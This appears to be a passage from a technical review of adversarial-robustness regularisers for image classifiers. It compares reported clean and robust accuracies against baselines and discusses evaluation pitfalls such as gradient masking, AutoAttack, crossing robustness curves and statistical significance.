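
| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Waseda and colleagues | 83.77% / 42.42% | 55.82% / 19.50% |
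| TRADES, Waseda and colleagues | 81.25% / 48.54% | 54.74% / 23.60% |
| Asymmetric penalty | 87.82% / 49.02% | 67.51% / 23.38% |
| Asymmetric penalty, averaged weights | 86.44% / 50.28% | 67.17% / 24.36% |
| Adversarial training, Wang and colleagues | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% |

The gains in clean accuracy are large against every baseline in the table, but the gains in robust accuracy depend heavily on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the robust improvement over adversarial training is 6.6 points with Waseda and colleagues' own baseline but 2.3 points with the better one. On CIFAR-100, the improvement disappears because Wang and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network is more robust than either version of the asymmetric method. Compared with that network, the method loses 1.6 points of robust accuracy and gains 11 points of clean accuracy, which is a very favourable trade but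 not an improvement in both.

### Robust alignment

Wang and colleagues singled out training images close to the decision boundary, which the network classified correctly but which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Varying the strength of the attack on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly affected final robustness. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on the boundary images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy with little benefit to robustness, so their method, robust alignment, uses weaker attacks on those images.

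It also adds a consistency penalty. For each image, it makes two altered versions, such as different crops, and attacks both. If a and b are the unattacked versions, a′ and b′ the attacked ones, and m a mixing weight, the penalty favours

$$f\big(m a' + (1-m)b'\big) \approx m f(a) + (1-m) f(b).$$

The prediction for a blend of two attacked images should thus be a blend of the predictions for the clean ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, for small perturbations, this regularises the network's derivatives. They describe it as acting on derivatives of all orders, but the sum in their theorem starts at the second order, so a linear function would incur no penalty however steep it was. In that respect the method resembles the curvature penalties that, on their own, gave no protection against ℓ∞ attacks on BlockMNIST. Here adversarial training provides the protection, and the penalty only has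 to make that protection generalise to new images.

The gains are small. The table shows averages over three runs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for the CIFAR data sets.

| Data set and network | Adversarial training | Robust alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
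| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

Both accuracies rose in five of the six cases, but the clean gain of 0.05 points for the wide network on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs. A second variant instead uses the loss from MART, a method that concentrates on misclassified images. This variant was better than MART on both measures, but its clean accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 79.70%, more than three points below that of ordinary adversarial training. Whether the regulariser improves both accuracies or trades one for the other can therefore depend on which adversarially trained baseline it is compared with.

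### Borrowing features from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Huang and colleagues suspected its internal features might help a classifier, because these features have to capture what is in a picture despite the noise. A simple classifier built on them withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but far less well than an adversarially trained one. The features also varied more from image to image than those of adversarially trained networks, which tend to lose detail as they become robust.

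Huang and colleagues used the features as a guide during adversarial training:

1. Attack a training image in the usual way and record the classifier's internal representation of the attacked copy.
2. Add a little noise to the clean image and record a frozen diffusion model's representation of it.
3. Pass the classifier's representation through a small trainable module, so that the two are comparable.
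4. Reward similarity between them, with weight λ, on top of the ordinary adversarial loss.

The diffusion model is used only during training, so it does not slow the classifier afterwards. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy were higher at every non-zero λ they tried than at λ = 0. The gain in robust accuracy levelled off at large λ, where the penalty begins to outweigh the adversarial loss. Advocates of moderate regularisation predict this pattern, except that λ = 0 here means full adversarial training.

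The source of the features matters as much as the strength of the penalty. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% they got without the penalty.

If the gains come from correcting overfitting, they should shrink as the training set grows. They clearly do on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The synthetic training images come from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10.

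| Network | Synthetic images | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% | 4.56 / 2.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% | 1.20 / 0.74 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| ViT-B | 20 million | 92.21% / 66.41% | 93.26% / 67.68% | 1.05 / 1.27 |
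| ViT-B | 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% | 0.78 / 0.72 |

Network size and training length also change between some rows, so the number of images may not be the only cause. Longer training can provide part of the benefit of alignment. With a million synthetic images, doubling the training time without alignment raised robust accuracy to 63.96%, almost as high as alignment achieved in half the time. Clean accuracy, however, remained 0.9 points lower than with alignment.

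The gains held up better on ImageNet. With four million synthetic images, alignment raised a ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30% and its robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%. A ViT-B's clean accuracy rose from 74.67% to 76.86% and its robust accuracy from 54.88% to 55.53%. ImageNet is harder and has many more classes, so these networks probably have more to gain from better features.

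### A stronger penalty with a lower clean accuracy

Liu and colleagues' method, D2R, trains two networks together. A small guide network learns from clean images, and the larger target network learns to match the guide's clean predictions when its input is under attack. A weight α sets how strictly the two networks' predictions must agree, and a second weight, β, controls a term that compares their predictions on clean images.

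Liu and colleagues write that clean and robust accuracy both increase with α. Their results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 contradict this:

| α | β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88.35% | 52.80% |
| 1 | 0 | 88.14% | 51.69% |
| 20 | 1 | 86.48% | 53.52% |
| 30 | 1 | 85.87% | 53.87% |
| 30 | 20 | 86.00% | 54.04% |

Clean accuracy fell from 88.14% at α = 1 to 85.87% at α = 30, while robust accuracy rose by about two points. The first, third and fourth rows make a fairer comparison because β stays at 1, and they show the same trade-off. Raising β from 1 to 20 improved both accuracies, but by less than 0.2 points each.

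The finished method, which also uses both networks to generate the attacks, scored 85.68% on clean accuracy and 54.65% on robust accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training scored lower on both, at 85.17% and 51.69%. LBGAT, the earlier guide-based method that Liu and colleagues built on, had higher clean accuracy (88.22%) but lower robust accuracy (52.23%). On CIFAR-100, the finished method beat LBGAT on both measures, by 1.08 and 0.28 points.

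### The same results against a standard network

The next table compares the main results with both baselines. Yang and colleagues trained their own standard networks. For the other rows, the standard accuracy comes from an earlier paper's network of the same architecture: 95.09% for a ResNet-18, 95.29% for a WideResNet-34-10, and 94.78% for the WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. Robust accuracy is measured with PGD for dropout, adaptive auto attack for softer labels, and AutoAttack for the rest.

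| Regulariser | Data set and network | Adversarially trained baseline | With regulariser | Standard network, clean | Clean accuracy still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout with TRADES, β = 3 | SVHN | 91.85% / 54.37% | 94.10% / 62.41% | 95.85% | 1.75 |
| Dropout with robust self-training | SVHN | 92.39% / 51.39% | 95.19% / 55.22% | 95.85% | 0.66 |
| Dropout with TRADES, β = 3 | CIFAR-10 | 85.55% / 46.63% | 86.43% / 49.01% | 93.81% | 7.38 |
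| Softer labels for hard images | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.19% / 51.80% | 87.13% / 54.03% | 94.78% | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric penalty | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77% / 42.42% | 87.82% / 49.02% | 95.09% | 7.27 |
| Robust alignment | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% | 95.09% | 11.40 |
| D2R, finished method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.17% / 51.69% | 85.68% / 54.65% | 95.29% | 9.61 |
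| Diffusion features | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% | 95.29% | 6.11 |
| Diffusion features, 20 million synthetic images | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% | 94.78% | 1.61 |

Every row but one shows a gain in both accuracy and robustness over adversarial training, but none shows a gain in both over standard training. The smallest gaps in clean accuracy from standard training are on SVHN and in the network trained with 20 million synthetic images. Even these gaps depend on leaving the standard network unchanged. Dropout also raised the standard SVHN network's clean accuracy, to 96.66%, which widens the smallest gap in the table from 0.66 to 1.47 points.

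Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, the ViT-B with 50 million synthetic images, has higher clean accuracy than the standard network on RobustBench (95.13% against 94.78%), and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 72.03% instead of zero. But the standard network has a different architecture and was trained on 50,000 images, and other standard networks have scored 95.2% to 96.0% with no synthetic data. The right comparison would be the same ViT-B with standard training on the same images.

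On ImageNet, the choice of baseline can change the result. The aligned ViT-B is about one percentage point more accurate on clean images than a standard ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone. But Huang and colleagues started from DINOv3, which had already been trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The standard ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K is a closer match, and the aligned network is almost eight points less accurate than that one.

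## Whether the reported gains are real

Even against the right baseline, an apparent gain in both robustness and accuracy can come from how researchers measured it. The attack may have missed perturbations that would fool the network, or the perturbation budget may be one of the few at which the new network is ahead. A small gain in clean accuracy may also be due to chance.

### Gradient masking

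PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist within the budget if training leaves loss gradients that are almost zero or point in unhelpful directions. This is called *gradient masking*. Robustness gains from regularisers deserve particular suspicion because many regularisers change the gradients that PGD uses.

The cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where m is the correct class's lead over the next-highest score. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a training loss by Pang and colleagues that tended to produce one score near 0 and others near −200. With a lead of 200, $e^{-m}$ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers most networks use, so the computed gradient is zero. A standard attack left the network with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When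 Tramèr and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with an attack loss suited to this network, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, where K is the number of classes, and raises every other target from 0 to α/K. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used label smoothing to train a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The table compares this network with an adversarially trained one at 8/255.

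| Attack | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| One step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| 18 starts, with varying target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 20 deliberately varied starts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made on a standard network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Label smoothing loses almost all of its robustness under the better attacks, while the adversarially trained network loses only about two points. Under PGD alone, label smoothing reaches 74.83% robust accuracy, which is 24 points above adversarial training and higher than the current RobustBench leader. Its clean accuracy is also 8 points higher than adversarial training's.

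Two results in the table would have been reason to doubt the reported gains even without a stronger attack. One large step fooled the smoothed network more often than PGD's 20 small steps, and so did adversarial examples made on a different network. Neither should happen if PGD comes close to the worst case.

The loss function partly explains this. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the targets are 19% for the correct class and 9% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, and a larger gap raises it. Training therefore keeps the scores in a narrow range, which Fu and colleagues measured as roughly −0.08 to 0.7. They argue that following the local slope then often leaves PGD stuck, though they say they don't fully understand why.

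The same problem can arise within adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates it with Mask-AT, which adds label smoothing to adversarial training. The network kept its high clean accuracy and did better under PGD, which looks like a joint gain. Some smoothing improves robustness, but too much reduces it. This is a reason to be careful with the softer labels of Lee and colleagues, whose gain on SVHN was much smaller under a stronger attack.

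### Logit pairing

Logits are the scores a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the difference between the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy, much as TRADES does with probabilities. They reported that ImageNet accuracy under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two penalties that need less computation and no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different clean images more alike, and logit squeezing makes all logits smaller.

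Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retested all three. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they varied only the settings of PGD:

| Training | Clean | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
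| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many separate peaks. An attack that takes small steps climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if that peak is too low to change the label. Larger steps can reach another peak, and using more starting points makes it more likely that one will be near a high peak. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts succeeded. An attack that estimates the slope from the network's outputs, without computing gradients, had the same difficulty and left logit squeezing at 54.1% with one start.

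The adversarial version is less clear-cut. It held up on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it was about three points more robust than adversarial training. But accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for a Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released, and another group reduced it to 0.6% for a full ImageNet network.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is meant to catch such failures without anyone having to tune it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

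1. *Auto-PGD with cross-entropy* starts with a step of twice the budget. It halves the step whenever progress stalls and then resumes from the best point found so far.
2. *Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio* uses a loss that does not depend on the size of the scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. *FAB* looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using the gradients of the scores instead of the loss.
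4. *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four. In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 50 changes neither the ratio nor the network's answers, but it shrinks $e^{-m}$ from 0.018 to about 10⁻⁸⁷.

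Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 of them, the difference was more than ten points. The table shows the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry et al. It also shows three networks, by Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al., on which at least one attack failed badly.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
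|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

### When AutoAttack is not enough

For Xiao's type of network, even 18.50% is too high. The network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't help an attack find the next. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves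 without the defence. The defence therefore made adversarial training less effective, probably because the attack used in training could no longer find adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, although most had already been tested in their original papers against attacks tailored to them. No single attack strategy worked on all 13. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench therefore lists both a network's AutoAttack accuracy and its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

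A tailored attack is most clearly needed when a defence adds something discontinuous, random or numerically unstable. Regularisers usually don't, but they do change the training loss, and Tramèr and colleagues advise reconsidering the attack's loss whenever that happens. When Finlay and colleagues tested their gradient penalty, gradient-based attacks were generally more effective than the gradient-free attack. This is some evidence against gradient masking, which often makes gradient-based attacks less effective than gradient-free ones. Their experiment predates AutoAttack, though, so their robust accuracies could still be somewhat too high.

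### Curves that cross

Each image has a smallest perturbation that fools the network, with size zero if the network already misclassifies the image. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images for which this size is greater than ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. Two networks' curves of robust accuracy against ε cross if one network's smallest perturbations are mostly moderate in size and the other has more very small and more very large ones.

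In Finlay and colleagues' experiment, which of two networks was more robust depended on the size of the ℓ∞ attack. Accuracy fell to 50% at about 2.3/255 for the network trained with a mild gradient penalty, and at 1.4/255 for the one trained with one-step adversarial training. A comparison at 2/255 would therefore favour the penalty. At the benchmark budget of 8/255, adversarial training did better, with 7.26% accuracy against 1.66% for the penalty.

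The results for their stronger penalties also cross. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. In each heading, the first number is the weight on the average gradient and the second is the weight on the largest gradient.

| ℓ2 budget | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.87% | 94.63% | 94.02% |
| 0.1 | 87.48% | 89.69% | 89.05% |
| 0.39 | 40.2% | 62.8% | 63.9% |

Each setting is best at one of the three budgets. The last two columns are so close that their order could be due to chance, but the weakest penalty clearly goes from first place to last. The ranking of networks adversarially trained at different strengths also changes with the test budget. In the ResNet-18 results from *Towards One-for-All Robustness*, the networks trained at 1/255 and 8/255 swap places between test budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

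Finlay and colleagues argue that the median distance describes robustness better than accuracy at a single budget does. But the median is also a single point on the curve of accuracy against budget, the point where accuracy is 50%, and it doesn't show that the curves cross at larger budgets.

A full curve of accuracy against attack budget can also expose a failed attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence by Verma and Swami that reportedly had almost 40% accuracy at this budget. Verma and Swami had taken the steep fall of their curve as evidence against gradient masking, but it levelled off far too high. Their attack had failed because a series of exponentials and logarithms in the defence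 made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and used a better attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%. True robust accuracy also cannot rise with the budget, so a rising curve, like the one from the one-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues, is another sign of a failed attack.

### Sampling error on 10,000 images

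A test set is a sample, and a different 10,000 images would give slightly different accuracies. If two networks have error rates p₁ and p₂ on n images and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

The table applies this to two of the best-known gains in clean accuracy and one loss. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 accuracies in the last two rows come from Tsipras and colleagues.

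| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild gradient penalty: 4.07% against 3.58% error | 0.49 points | 0.27 points | 1.8 |
| MNIST, weak adversarial examples: 99.31% against 99.43% accuracy | 0.12 points | 0.11 points | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255: 92.20% against 79.57% accuracy | 12.63 points | 0.48 points | 26 |

If there were no true difference, chance would produce a ratio of at least 1.8 about 7% of the time and one of at least 1.1 about 28% of the time, but practically never one of 26. The robust gains are also far too large to be due to chance. With the mild penalty, error at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 fell by 40 points, or about 67 standard errors. When clean and robust accuracy both seem to improve, sampling error is therefore a reason to doubt the clean gain, but rarely the robust one.

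### Paired tests

The calculation above is too pessimistic, because both networks saw the same test images and some images are hard for almost any network. Errors that both networks make reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore counts only the images on which exactly one is wrong. If the baseline alone misclassifies b images and the regularised network alone misclassifies c, the ratio becomes

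$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} .$$

For the gradient penalty, the baseline made 407 errors and the regularised network 358, so b − c is 49. If the errors were independent, the networks would share about 15, and the ratio would again be 1.8. With 200 shared errors, b is 207, c is 158 and the ratio is 2.6. The ratio passes 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, once the networks share 70 errors. Two networks of the same design very probably share more than that, so the difference between these two networks is probably not due to chance in the selection of test images.

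The MNIST gain is harder to defend. The networks made 69 and 57 errors, and they would have to share at least 45 of them for the ratio to reach 1.96. Neither paper reports the overlap, although anyone with both networks' predictions could easily compute it.

### Training seeds

A paired test compares two particular networks, not two training methods. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the images, and the *seed* that fixes these random choices can change the final accuracy. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. With k runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/k).

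Finlay and colleagues do not report s, the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs, for their networks. Woods and colleagues found about 0.2 points for a different network on CIFAR-10. At that value, a gain of 0.49 points between single runs is 1.7 standard deviations of the difference, which is suggestive at best. The same gain averaged over five runs of each method would be 3.9 standard deviations. If s were only 0.1, the gain would be 3.5 standard deviations even between single runs. The gain may well be real, but the strength of the evidence depends on the value of s for these networks.

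Variation between runs can also create an apparent trade-off. For example, a loss of clean accuracy on MNIST disappeared when Raghunathan and colleagues used a different random initialisation.

### Choosing the strength on the test set

If researchers try many regularisation strengths and report the best test accuracy, they select partly for luck. The MNIST figure of 99.43% is the highest of 12 settings. If all 12 networks had a true accuracy of 99.31% and made independent errors, each measurement would have a standard error of 0.08 points, and the best of the 12 would on average exceed the true accuracy by about 0.13 points, slightly more than the reported gain. For the gradient penalty, where the reported result is the best of five settings, the same calculation gives 0.23 points, about half the reported gain.

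These figures overstate the bias, because the networks share errors and some of the stronger settings really were worse. In the MNIST results, also, all four networks with the weakest budgets beat the standard network and none of the other eight did, a pattern that would not be especially likely by chance alone. But all four were compared with the same standard network, which would come last of the five one time in five even if they were all equally good.

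The bias does not require bad intent. It arises even when a paper lists every setting, if readers quote only the best result. The remedy is to choose the regularisation strength on separate validation images and use the test set only once.

Choosing the regularisation strength with a weak attack is worse, because it can select for gradient masking. Fu and colleagues tried a range of smoothing factors and kept 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. This made sense for exposing the problem, but someone who used the same procedure to build a robust network would get the setting that best defeats PGD, which may not be the most robust one.

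### What a convincing report needs

The baseline should have the same architecture, training data and augmentation as the regularised network, and be tuned just as carefully. Otherwise, the gain may only reflect a poor baseline. Bunzel mentions an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that appeared to beat its standard counterpart by 21.08 points. The advantage disappeared when Bunzel corrected the standard network's accuracy.

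Both methods should be run with several seeds, and the report should give the spread as well as the average. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.2 points, five runs of each method are enough to establish a half-point gain, but a gain of 0.1 points would need more than 30 runs of each to reach even two standard errors. The regularisation strength should be chosen on validation images. A paired test on the final networks needs no extra training.

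A report of robust accuracy should at least use AutoAttack and give separate results for its four attacks, so that readers can see whether one of them failed. If those results differ widely, or if the method changes how the network computes its answer, the report should also include an attack designed for that method. Finally, it should plot both networks' accuracy from a perturbation budget of zero to the budget at which accuracy reaches zero, including several very small budgets.
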